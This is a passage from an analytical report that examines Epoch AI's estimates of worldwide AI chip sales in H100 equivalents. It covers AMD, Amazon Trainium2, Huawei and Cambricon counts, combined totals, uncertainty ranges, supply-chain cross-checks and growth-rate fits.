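The four models that account for most of AMD's sales all give between 88,000 and 106,000 H100e per $1 billion, so the mix of models affects computing power much less for AMD than for Google. The main risks to the estimate are the revenue split and the prices. For July–September 2025, the table lists about 114,000 chips, equivalent to about 203,000 H100e. Raising Instinct's share of revenue from 40% to 53% would raise that quarter's computing power from about 170,000 to 225,000 H100e.

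The mix does affect individual rows. The January table lists about 114,000 MI300As, although El Capitan used only 44,500. Other supercomputers may account for some of the rest. The table also shows more MI300As in the last quarter of 2024 than in any other quarter, although sales were already falling by then according to the documentation. Across all models, AMD's total through September 2025 is about 790,000 chips, or 1 million H100e, roughly a third of the computing power of Google's TPUs.

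The evidence on AMD is thinner for 2026. Epoch AI updated the sales database on 24 November 2026, according to its *AI chips*, but its documentation of AMD's revenue stops at the third quarter of 2025. A reader can extend the estimate by taking the data-center revenue AMD reports for a later quarter, assuming a share for Instinct, and multiplying that amount by about 100,000 H100e per $1 billion. This gives a usable figure for the chips in the table, but models newer than the MI355X need their own prices and speeds. The code also differs from the written method in one detail. Since January, Epoch AI has drawn AMD's prices from a log-normal distribution, as it does for Nvidia, instead of treating every price in the range as equally likely.

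## Counting Amazon's, Huawei's and Cambricon's chips

Amazon installs its Trainium chips in its own data centers and rents out time on them, so Epoch AI can't estimate their number by dividing chip sales revenue by price. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei's Ascend chips either. Cambricon, by far the smallest of the three, publishes how many units it sells each year.

### How Epoch AI reached 2.5 million Trainium2 chips

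Anthropic uses far more Trainium chips than any other company, and Amazon has built data centers for it under the name Project Rainier. Epoch AI tracks two of these sites, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Canton, Mississippi, using satellite images and Amazon's statements. In January 2026 You and colleagues estimated that New Carlisle had about 1 million Trainium2 chips and Canton about 300,000. They took these to be about half of all Trainium2 chips:

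total = chips in the two data centers ÷ their share of all Trainium2 chips

Dividing 1.3 million by slightly more than half gives 2.5 million. The stated range of 2 to 3 million corresponds to shares of 65% to 43%.

Some evidence suggested that the total was well above 1.3 million. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, before the two sites opened, was about 15% of what it had at the end of the year. But much of the other evidence concerned older chips, such as the 80,000 Trainium1s that ran Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2024, and was little help in estimating the number of Trainium2s.

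Other evidence suggested that the two sites had most of the chips. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, just after the sites came online. If they accounted for all of that growth, they brought in about 60% of the quarter's Trainium2 revenue, and New Carlisle kept growing afterward. Morgan Stanley had also forecast in early 2025 that TSMC would produce 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year, which You and colleagues thought now looked like an underestimate.

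### Amazon's disclosure and the source of the error

On 5 February 2026, Amazon (2026) announced in its quarterly results that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI did not adopt this figure until 23 March, so for more than six weeks its data included about 1.8 times as many Trainium2 chips as Amazon had disclosed. The correction lowered the world total by about 740,000 H100e.

Epoch AI had also lowered its count for the two data centers, which makes it possible to separate the two errors:

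| | January estimate | Revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 chips in the two data centers | 1.3 million | 1.03 million |
| Their share of all Trainium2 chips | 52% | 74% |
| Total | 2.5 million | 1.4 million |

The share was the larger error. Correcting it alone would have lowered the estimate to about 1.8 million, while correcting only the data-center count would have lowered it to 2 million. This comparison depends on the revised count, which is also uncertain. If New Carlisle had only 500,000 chips, the bottom of Epoch AI's current range, the share would be 59% and the data-center count would be the larger error.

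Epoch AI's first count relied heavily on Amazon's target of 1 million chips at New Carlisle by the end of 2025. Epoch AI noted that nobody had confirmed these chips were running, but thought Amazon had very likely acquired them. Its revised methodology treats the million as a plan. Amazon had confirmed nearly 500,000 chips by October, and Epoch AI now estimates about 714,000 in late December. In its February results, Amazon still described Project Rainier as having "500,000+" chips.

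The range excluded Amazon's figure of 1.4 million chips because it allowed only the two data centers' share of the total to vary. With 1.3 million chips in those data centers, a total of 1.4 million would put their share at 93%, which contradicts SemiAnalysis' estimate that about 15% of Anthropic's capacity came before these sites. To include 1.4 million, the range would also have had to allow for fewer chips in the data centers.

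Epoch AI was also more confident than the evidence justified. It wrote beside the Trainium2 entries in its January table that it was relatively confident shipments exceeded 2 million, and it gave no 90% intervals for those entries. A user could easily have taken 2 million as a safe minimum.

The supply-chain evidence would have given a better answer. SemiAnalysis estimated that Trainium2 production roughly quadrupled from 2024 to 2025. Combining this with Morgan Stanley's lower forecast of 1.1 million chips for 2025 gives about 275,000 for 2024 and a total of 1.4 million. The close agreement is probably partly luck, since the forecast was nearly a year old, but the forecast was still a reason to widen the range.

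### What a better model of the same evidence gives

Epoch AI later built a model of the data-center evidence that varies both the number of chips and their share of the total:

| Input | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle | 714,000 | 500,000–1 million |
| Chips at the Mississippi site | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 |
| The two sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips | – | 70–85% |
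| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips | – | 60–90% |
| **Total Trainium2 chips** | **1.9 million** | **1.3–2.7 million** |

Using the middle of each share range gives a rough check of the result. The two sites then have 0.775 × 0.75, or 58%, of all Trainium2 chips, so the total is 1.03 million divided by 0.58, or about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's simulation gives 1.9 million.

Amazon's figure falls inside this interval, but Epoch AI already knew the figure when it published the model, so this is weak evidence that the method works. The central estimate is 36% too high. The model gives 1.4 million only if both shares are near the top of their ranges, for example 85% and 87%. So Anthropic's share of Trainium2 was probably higher than Epoch AI assumed, unless the data-center count is still too high.

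Epoch AI now takes its chip count from Amazon and uses the model only to illustrate what the data-center evidence implies. The top of the model's range is twice the bottom, even with good satellite images and a dominant customer. Anyone estimating another company's chips from a few known data centers is likely to face a similar range.

### What "landed" means

"Landed" could mean delivered, which is what Epoch AI tries to count, or in operation. Amazon also described Trainium2 as "fully subscribed", meaning customers had committed to using all of it, which suggests that "landed" meant in operation. If so, more chips were delivered than Amazon's figure shows, because it leaves out those awaiting installation.

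The date of Amazon's figure has the opposite effect. The figure appears to describe early February, but Epoch AI needs a total for the end of December. At Epoch AI's estimated rate for late 2025, about 650,000 chips in six months, Amazon would have received roughly 125,000 chips in the five weeks in between. Subtracting them would lower the year-end total by 9%.

Epoch AI leaves the estimate at 1.4 million and suggests an error of perhaps 10%. Rounding adds little to that error. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*, and he would probably have said 1.5 million if the number had been that high.

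The timing of deliveries is less certain than the total. Epoch AI now assigns about 300,000 Trainium2 chips to 2024, 450,000 to the first half of 2025 and 650,000 to the second. That makes 750,000 by mid-2025, the same number Epoch AI estimates were already at the two Rainier sites, which would leave none for Amazon's other data centers or for Anthropic's earlier capacity. Either the mid-2025 Rainier estimate is too high or Amazon received more of the chips early, so the quarterly entries are a poor basis for measuring Amazon's growth.

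The number of older Amazon chips is even less certain, but it affects the total less. SemiAnalysis' production chart implies about 200,000 Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024, while Omdia's total for Amazon implies about 1 million. At the 0.19 H100e per chip in the January table, these counts amount to 38,000 and 192,000 H100e, compared with about 940,000 for Trainium2.

### Trainium3 and Amazon's chips in 2026

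Epoch AI's count leaves out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce about 180,000 of these chips that year. Even if each were only as fast as a Trainium2, they would add about 120,000 H100e, or 13% of the Trainium2 total. Fewer had probably reached data centers by the end of the year, because production comes before delivery and, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025), Amazon expected fuller volumes only from the beginning of 2026.

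The omission was therefore small in the January estimate, but it becomes serious in 2026. In February, Amazon reported that customers were already running work on Trainium3 and that it expected buyers to commit to nearly all of the supply by mid-year.

The most useful later figure comes from Amazon (2026), which reported in its April results that more than 2.1 million AI chips had landed in the previous 12 months. More than half were Trainium, so at least 1.05 million Trainium chips landed in that period. Epoch AI's revised timeline has about 875,000 Trainium2 chips arriving from April to December 2025, so at least 175,000 more Trainium chips must have arrived in early 2026. Adding these to the 1.4 million gives at least about 1.6 million Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips by spring.

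The April figure also supports the March correction. Epoch AI's January table had nearly 1.6 million Trainium2 chips arriving from April to December 2025. That would be about three quarters of all the AI chips Amazon received that year, and Amazon would probably have claimed a larger share than "more than half".

Amazon's revenue figures are harder to use. In July, Amazon (2026) put the annual revenue rate of its chips business above $25 billion but did not say how many Trainium chips that included. The business also includes Graviton, an ordinary processor, and Nitro, another chip line. The $10 billion reported in February covered only Trainium and Graviton, while the $20 billion reported in April also included Nitro, so part of the apparent doubling comes from the broader definition.

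Jassy said in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million chips a year, slightly more than the 2.1 million that arrived in the year to April. Jassy's figure seems to include Nvidia's chips as well as Amazon's own. If half were Trainium, Amazon would be adding about 1.1 million of them a year, but their computing power would depend on how many were Trainium3.

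Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the October call. If Amazon sells the chips and reports the revenue separately, Epoch AI could estimate the number sold by dividing that revenue by a price, as it does for Nvidia.

### Choosing between estimates of Huawei's output

Huawei's main AI chips in 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the newer, faster 910C. Most estimates of 910B shipments in 2024 were similar. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr reported about 400,000, and SemiAnalysis and the research firm Bernstein each estimated 450,000, but the Financial Times gave only 200,000. Epoch AI chose 400,000 and added the 50,000 910Cs that SemiAnalysis estimated for that chip's first limited production.

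The estimates for 2025 differ much more. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to have switched mostly to the 910C, while Bernstein expected equal numbers of the 910B and 910C. Bloomberg reported a figure only for the 910C, and the US Commerce Department gave a total of just 200,000 Ascends. The last column of the table converts each estimate to H100e using the ratios in Epoch AI's January data, about 0.34 for the 910B and 0.77 for the 910C.

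| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 | – | 230,000 for the 910C alone |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000, depending on the mix |
| Epoch AI | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

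SemiAnalysis' total is 15% higher than Bernstein's in number of chips but about 40% higher in computing power, because a 910C counts for more than twice as much as a 910B.

For Huawei, Epoch AI largely follows SemiAnalysis, which specializes in semiconductors and whose estimate is much more detailed than the others. Epoch AI had the other figures only from press reports, without the calculations behind them. Preferring SemiAnalysis is reasonable, but it makes the Huawei estimate depend mainly on one firm.

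The Commerce Department's low figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Huawei relied on imported high-bandwidth memory and on processor dies from TSMC until the US tightened its export controls. A count of purely Chinese production would leave out Ascend chips made with these parts, even though those chips add just as much to China's computing power. If so, the two estimates measure different things, and 200,000 understates total output.

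### Converting Ascends into H100 equivalents

Huawei's chips also have uncertain speeds. Published 16-bit figures for the 910B run from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, partly because it comes in several versions. The 910C's are 780 to 800 trillion. Epoch AI doubles these to estimate 8-bit speed, which gives 560 to 800 trillion for the 910B and about 1,500 to 1,600 trillion for the 910C. Dividing the middle of each range by the H100's 1,979 trillion and multiplying by the number of chips gives:

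- 910B: 200,000 × 680 ÷ 1,979 = 69,000 H100e
- 910C: 600,000 × 1,550 ÷ 1,979 = 470,000 H100e

The sum is 539,000 H100e. Epoch AI's simulation, which also varies the number of chips, gives 530,000, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The same method gives 180,000 for 2024, so the two years total about 710,000 H100e.

The doubling for the 910C is the least secure step, because the chip has no published 8-bit specification. If it ran 8-bit arithmetic no faster than 16-bit, as Google's TPU v4 does, the 2025 total would fall to about 310,000. Published speeds for the 910B vary more widely, but that matters less because the 910B supplies only about 13% of the total.

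The 90% interval is probably too narrow. Bernstein's numbers give 390,000 H100e, well below the interval's lower bound of 450,000, so the interval implies that Bernstein is very unlikely to be right. The January table describes its Huawei unit intervals as "relatively unprincipled" and cautions against taking them too literally. As with the first Trainium2 estimate, the interval mostly reflects the uncertainty that remains after choosing one reading of the evidence.

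Epoch AI divides each year's chips equally among the four quarters, so its estimate of Huawei's computing power jumps from 45,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2024 to 132,000 in the first quarter of 2025. The real increase was presumably more gradual.

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its 910C output in 2026, from about 300,000 chips to about 600,000. That would be about 460,000 H100e, which is no more than Epoch AI already estimates for 2025. Doubling Epoch AI's own figure would give 1.2 million chips, but Bloomberg's report doesn't support that number because it started from a lower base. The plan is also not evidence of what Huawei produced, and export controls make it harder to judge because Huawei would need enough memory and dies from other sources to replace the imports.

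### Deriving Cambricon's sales from its annual report

Cambricon is a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2016. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes its chips. Epoch AI counts only the Siyuan 590, which has brought in nearly all of Cambricon's AI chip revenue since 2024.

Cambricon's annual report gives 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold in 2025, but these totals include cheap "edge" chips for use outside data centers. Epoch AI estimates the number of edge chips and subtracts it. It first calculates the 2024 totals from the report's growth rates, 409.84% for production and 201.57% for sales.

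| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Units produced in 2024 | 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 | about 25,000 |
| Units sold in 2024 | 117,436 ÷ 3.0157 | about 38,900 |
| Edge chips sold in 2024 | 38,900 − 25,000 | about 13,900 |
| Price of an edge chip | 6.54 million yuan ÷ 13,900 | about 471 yuan |
| Edge chips sold in 2025 | 3.39 million yuan ÷ 471 yuan | about 7,200 |
| Siyuan 590s sold in 2025 | 117,436 − 7,200 | about 110,200 |

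The third step is the weakest because it treats all the units Cambricon produced in 2024 as Siyuan 590s, although the production figure covers every product line. Epoch AI justifies this with independent estimates that Cambricon shipped 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s that year. Reports that ByteDance bought about 20,000 are consistent with those estimates, since Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue.

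An error in the edge chip estimate would hardly change the 2025 result. If edge chips cost half as much as Epoch AI calculates, Cambricon sold about 14,400 of them and 103,000 Siyuan 590s. If it sold no edge chips, it sold 117,436 Siyuan 590s.

The average price provides another check on the chip count. Dividing Cambricon's 2025 cloud revenue of 6.48 billion yuan by 110,200 chips gives about 58,800 yuan per chip, or $8,500. Press reports from September 2025 put the market price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, and large customers probably paid less. The average price was 26% higher than in 2024, which Epoch AI attributes to an early discount for ByteDance and to stronger demand after the US stopped exports of Nvidia's H20.

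At 0.26 H100e each, the 110,200 Siyuan 590s come to about 29,000 H100e, around one twentieth of Huawei's 2025 total. The 0.26 figure uses a reported 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second. Other reports give 345 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic. Doubling that to get an 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI does for Huawei, would give 0.35 H100e per chip and about 38,000 in total, so the chip's speed is a larger source of error than the number sold.

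Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 units, according to Bloomberg, but at most 300,000 of them would be Siyuan 590s or the newer Siyuan 690. Epoch AI's summary of yearly volumes lists the full 500,000 beside those two chips, which could mislead someone extending the estimate. If Cambricon sold 300,000 Siyuan 590s, they would add about 78,000 H100e. A faster 690 would raise the total, but Epoch AI did not expect large-scale production of it before the second half of the year.

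## Adding up the chips and judging the total

Once each chip model has a count and a rating against the H100, the world total is simple addition. The table Epoch AI published on 28 January 2026 has 127 entries, one for each chip model in each quarter. Adding the entries by designer gives the following totals.

| Designer | Sales included up to | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
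| Nvidia | 26 October 2025 | 9.5 million | 11.4 million | 63% |
| Google | 2 November 2025 | 5.7 million | 3.1 million | 17% |
| Amazon | December 2025 | 3.5 million | 1.9 million | 10% |
| AMD | September 2025 | 0.8 million | 1.0 million | 6% |
| Huawei | December 2025 | 1.3 million | 0.7 million | 4% |
| Total | | 20.7 million | 18.1 million | 100% |

The total is well above the "more than 15 million" that Epoch AI had announced three weeks earlier, even though it includes only 26 days of Nvidia's sales after September. One reason is that Epoch AI revised its estimate for Google's chips on 29 January, which added about 0.8 million H100e. Without that revision, the total would be about 17.3 million.

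Epoch AI probably also stopped its launch total at the end of September 2025, the last quarter with complete data for every designer. The January entries up to then total 16.5 million H100e, or about 15.8 million without the Google revision, which rounds down naturally to "more than 15 million".

### From 18 million to 20 million

Two changes update the January total to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's lower count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips removes about 0.7 million H100e, and the late-2025 sales missing from that total add about 3.1 million.

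The figures for the late sales come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which gives totals for October to December 2025: 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. Huawei's number matches the one in the January table, so Voronoi's figures very likely come from a later version of Epoch AI's data.

| Step | Change in H100e | Running total |
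|---|---|---|
| January table | | 18.1 million |
| Lower Trainium2 count | −0.7 million | 17.3 million |
| Nvidia, 27 October to December | +2.2 million | 19.6 million |
| Google, November and December | +0.7 million | 20.3 million |
| AMD, October to December | +0.2 million | 20.5 million |

In May 2026 Epoch AI put cumulative sales at about 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025 and roughly 20 million at the end of the year. The same corrections give 16.0 million and 20.5 million. This agreement shows that no other large revision happened between January and May, but it doesn't test the estimate, since both sets of numbers come from the same data.

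The exact total for the 24 November 2026 update is the sum of the H100e column in Epoch AI's downloadable file, but Epoch AI's growth figures give a good idea of the total's size. Li found that global computing power had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Sales through June 2025 come to about 12.2 million H100e after the Trainium2 correction, so the total a year later would be about 32 million.

Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Applying that rate to the 4.5 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025 gives a total of about 33 million at the end of June 2026 and 42 million at the end of September. By this estimate, 15 million was less than half the total by late 2026, so anyone quoting it should give its date.

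### Chips the total leaves out

The dataset has no entries for chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras or Groq. Meta paid Broadcom $987 million in 2024, which gives a rough upper limit for Meta's chips. If that money bought as much computing power per dollar as Google's TPU v6e, Meta got about 220,000 H100e, or 4% of everything sold that year. The real number was probably lower, because the v6e was unusually good value.

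The best evidence about the omitted designers as a group comes from the parts that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together used about 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in 2025 and about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value. If other designers had used all the rest and got as much computing power per unit, they would have added 11 to 15% to those four companies' total. But the rest also includes idle packaging lines and memory bought by Chinese companies, so the omitted chips probably add less than 10%. This limit doesn't cover Cerebras and Groq, whose main chips didn't use high-bandwidth memory, but both companies were small next to Nvidia.

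Epoch AI uses the phrase "less than 10%" to describe the combined share of production that AMD, Amazon and Huawei had at the start of 2024. These companies' sales before that year are missing. The January table doesn't support the figure, because the three companies supply 25% of the computing power in its entries for January to March 2024. More than half of that 25% comes from Amazon, whose 2024 chips Epoch AI spread evenly over the year although many must have arrived later.

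The disagreement has little effect on the total. Nvidia and Google sold only about 1.6 million H100e in 2022 and 2023. Even if the other three companies had supplied a quarter of all computing power in those years, the gap would be about 0.5 million H100e, or 2.5% of the total at the end of 2025. Sales before 2022 would add roughly another third of a million H100e.

The effect of leaving out gaming chips is harder to judge. According to Epoch AI, data-center products have brought in more than 80% of Nvidia's revenue since 2024, so gaming chips are a small part of its business. But they cost much less for the same raw speed, so their share of total speed is larger than their share of revenue. Leaving them out makes sense when measuring the computing power available to AI companies, since large companies rarely train or serve models on them. It would be a serious gap in an estimate of how many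 people could run a small model at home.

Epoch AI's total counts chips sold, so it leaves out finished data-center chips that nobody had bought. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China. Epoch AI estimates that US export controls left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s in April 2025. Together these chips amount to about 0.8 million H100e, which a count of all existing chips would include.

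### How much retired chips would change the total

Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have failed or gone out of use, and it calls the effect negligible. It gives a typical lifespan of three to six years. The size of the effect depends on how chips go out of use, so the next table applies three assumptions about this to the 20.5 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

| Assumption | H100e lost by the end of 2025 | Share of total |
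|---|---|---|
| Every chip lasts exactly three years | 0.3 million | 1% |
| Owners have retired everything sold before 2024 | 1.6 million | 8% |
| One fifth of the remaining chips fail each year | 3.0 million | 15% |

If chips last a few years and then wear out, Epoch AI is right, because companies bought two thirds of all the computing power in 2025. A steady failure rate lowers the total more because it also removes new chips. The third assumption gives an average life of five years, but it removes ten times as much computing power as a fixed life of three years.

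The third case is probably too pessimistic, since owners can repair or replace many chips that fail early. But it shows that knowing chips last about five years isn't enough to estimate how many are still working. Yearly failure rates would help with that estimate.

### Combining the ranges

Most entries in the January table have a 90% interval. Adding all the low ends and all the high ends gives a range of 15.0 to 21.7 million H100e. This is a 90% interval for the total only if all the errors move together, so that when one entry is too high, all the others are too.

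If the errors are independent, many of them cancel. Each entry has a 5% chance of falling below its low end, so the chance that two independent entries both do is 1 in 400. For the 115 entries with ranges, it is practically zero. The usual approximation for independent errors is:

half-width of the total = √(sum of the squared half-widths of the parts)

The next table uses this formula for the errors it treats as independent, and simple addition for those it treats as shared.

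| Assumption about errors | Range for the January total |
|---|---|
| Every entry's error is independent | 17.5–18.6 million |
| Each company's entries share their errors, but companies are independent | 15.9–20.3 million |
| All entries share their errors | 15.0–21.7 million |

The middle row is the most realistic. Epoch AI uses one price range for all the H100s and H200s sold in a year, so if the price is too high in March, it is also too high in September. It derived the B300's price from the B200's. It also splits each fiscal quarter between two calendar quarters, so one mistake often affects two entries.

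Some errors within a company do partly cancel. Nvidia's total revenue is fixed, so any money that Epoch AI wrongly assigns to one chip is missing from another. At 2025 prices, $1 billion buys about 39,000 H100e as H100s or 68,000 as B200s, so moving $1 billion from H100s to B200s raises the total by only about 29,000 H100e.

Some errors also affect the estimates for more than one company. For example, the price of memory affects both the production cost of a TPU and the extra amount Epoch AI adds for the B300. These shared errors make the true range a little wider than the one in the middle row.

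The range should be calculated by adding up all the chips within each run of the Monte Carlo simulation and measuring how the totals vary across runs. Anyone can do this for Nvidia, Google and AMD with Epoch AI's public code, as long as the simulation draws shared inputs such as prices once per run rather than separately for each entry. The published table isn't enough because it gives only the ends of each range and doesn't show which errors are correlated.

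### Why the range can still be wrong

Even a correctly combined range covers only the uncertainties included in the model. Amazon's entries have no ranges, so Amazon adds no uncertainty to the calculation above, even though its Trainium2 count turned out to be the least accurate part of the table.

The Trainium2 correction lowered the total by 0.7 million H100e, the revision of Google's chips raised it by 0.8 million, and using the shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive would raise it by about 0.9 million. Each of these changes is larger than the margin of 0.6 million on either side that comes from treating every entry as independent. The first two corrected wrong assumptions, not random errors within a range.

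More simulation runs would not have helped, because the problem was in the inputs. The only remedy is to allow for more mistakes like those already found. The range in the middle row of the table is about 12% in either direction. Adding three more independent errors of 4 or 5% each, similar to the three known ones, widens it to about 15%. For the 20.5 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, this gives a range of roughly 17 to 24 million. This range is a judgment, but it is safer than any of the three in the table.

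### Checking the total against the supply of parts

According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, one purpose of the model that compares chip sales with the supply of parts is to check the sales estimates.

The calculation has a demand side and a supply side. For demand, Epoch AI takes the number of chips from its own sales database, dates each sale eight to ten weeks earlier, when the factories used the parts, and adds unfinished and unsold chips. It then multiplies by the parts in each chip and allows for defective ones. For supply, it uses evidence from manufacturers and analysts.

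| Part | Evidence on supply | Share used by the four US designers in 2025 | How much higher their chip count could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory makers' revenue and market shares | 90% | 11% |
| Advanced packaging | Analysts' reports of TSMC's capacity | 87% | 15% |
| Advanced silicon wafers | TSMC's revenue divided by wafer prices | 10% | About tenfold |

The last column gives the calculated increase in the chip count that would use up the whole supply, assuming the mix of chips stays the same. The wafer supply doesn't help rule out an overcount, because phones and other products use most wafers, but the memory and packaging supplies make a large overcount unlikely. In its simulation, Epoch AI found about a 5% chance that the four companies needed more memory than the world produced in 2025, and almost no chance of this for packaging.

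But the check is too loose to catch the errors that have come up. The January table listed 2 million Trainium2 chips arriving in 2025, and a correction cut this to about 1.1 million. With the corrected count, Amazon used about 6% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The old count would have raised this to about 11% and the four companies' share to 95%, which is high but possible.

Undercounts are even harder to find, because unused supply has many explanations. Nvidia's disclosure suggests that Epoch AI missed about 460,000 Blackwell chips. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory and a B300 has 288, so at about $15 per gigabyte, memory for those chips would cost around $1.6 billion. About $3.5 billion worth of memory was left over in 2025, enough for all of them. The parts data therefore can't show whether Nvidia's figure or Epoch AI's is more accurate.

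### How independent the check is

Only the supply figures are independent of the sales database, so an overcount goes unnoticed until demand passes supply. Comparisons with outside analysts are better evidence, because some of them estimate how much packaging or memory a company used without starting from Epoch AI's counts. Epoch AI gives these comparisons:

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
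|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's packaging wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's packaging wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's packaging wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research); 96,000 for Broadcom (JP Morgan) |
| Google's packaging wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 for Broadcom (JP Morgan) |
| Nvidia's share of memory, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| AMD's share of memory, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) |
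| Amazon's share of memory, 2025 | 6% | 8% (TrendForce) |

The agreement on Nvidia matters most because Nvidia supplies most of the total. One estimate comes from an analyst who follows packaging orders and the other from a model based on revenue, so they could easily have differed by far more than 3%. JP Morgan's figures for Google are 19 to 37% higher than Epoch AI's, but they cover everything Broadcom packages, including chips for Meta. TrendForce's higher shares for AMD and Amazon could mean Epoch AI counts too few of their chips. They could also reflect memory the companies bought in advance, which Epoch AI doesn't model for Amazon.

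These comparisons are not fully independent of Epoch AI's estimate, because it takes its packaging capacity figures partly from SemiWiki and TrendForce and then checks its results against estimates from the same two firms. The comparisons also cover only the number of chips and their parts, so they can't confirm the conversion to H100 equivalents, which depends on chip speed.

The parts model doesn't cover Huawei, but memory imports allow a rough check of its chip count. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, just before US controls took effect. A Huawei 910B uses four stacks. If a 910C, which combines two such processors, uses eight, then the 800,000 Huawei chips that Epoch AI counts for 2025 needed about 5.6 million stacks. Huawei could have made them from that month's imports alone if it got most of the memory.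 But SemiAnalysis is also the main source for the chip count, so this shows only that its two estimates are compatible.

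## Measuring how fast the total grows

The day after it released the database, Epoch AI estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (2026) that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, quarterly sales double every 7 months (6 to 8).

Epoch AI added up the H100e sold in each quarter, took the logarithm of each total and fitted a straight line through the results:

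ln(quarterly sales) = a + b × number of the quarter

yearly growth factor = e^(4b)

Steady percentage growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the slope b gives the growth rate. A yearly factor of 3.3 corresponds to a slope of about 0.30, or 35% growth per quarter. The doubling time follows from the yearly factor:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

- For 3.3-fold growth: 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.194 = 7.0 months
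- For 2.5-fold growth: 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916 = 9.1 months

The second rate comes from a revision by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on 29 October 2026. They found that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023. The difference matters for forecasts because, after two years, sales growing 3.3-fold a year would be 1.7 times as large as sales growing 2.5-fold.

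Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is easy to confuse with the 7-month figure for the total, but it tracks the record for a single site and is a poor measure of world sales.

### Why the growth rate fell

A single line fitted to several years gives roughly their average growth rate. If sales grow 6-fold in one year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two, they grow 37.5-fold in total, which averages 3.3-fold a year. That average is too high for the two most recent years.

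The real numbers are less tidy. These are the quarterly totals from Epoch AI's table of 28 January 2026, in thousands of H100e:

| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47 | 71 | 74 | 91 |
| 2023 | 117 | 245 | 394 | 534 |
| 2024 | 925 | 1,119 | 1,361 | 1,903 |
| 2025 | 2,718 | 3,047 | 3,892 | 1,547 (incomplete) |

Sales grew slowly in 2022 and then rose 5.9-fold between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A line fitted to the seven quarters from January 2024 to September 2025 gives 2.7-fold growth a year, with a 90% interval of about 2.5 to 3.0. The January data therefore already showed the slower rate if the line started in 2024.

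Fitting a line to all the quarters up to September 2025 gives 3.9-fold growth, compared with the published 3.3. Adding the incomplete last quarter lowers this to 3.4 and widens the 90% interval from 3.6–4.2 to 2.9–4.0, much closer to the published 2.7–4.1. Epoch AI therefore probably included the incomplete quarter in its fit. The remaining difference may be because Epoch AI published the growth rate before it revised its estimates for Google's chips, and that revision raised its figures for recent sales.

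If so, two problems in the January estimate partly cancelled each other out. The line included both the 2023 surge and slower years, which made recent growth look too fast, while the incomplete quarter made it look slower. Replacing the incomplete quarter with the later figure of about 4.5 million H100e gives 3.7-fold growth since 2022.

Epoch AI provides the data as a downloadable file, updated daily, with an example notebook, so anyone can rerun the fit. The most important step is to remove the rows marked as incomplete, because the most recent quarter is usually incomplete and the last point strongly affects the slope of the line.

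### What missing early data does to the fit

AMD, Amazon and Huawei first appear in the table in January 2024, so part of that quarter's increase from 534,000 to 925,000 H100e comes from counting more companies. The combined total for Nvidia and Google rose only to 693,000.

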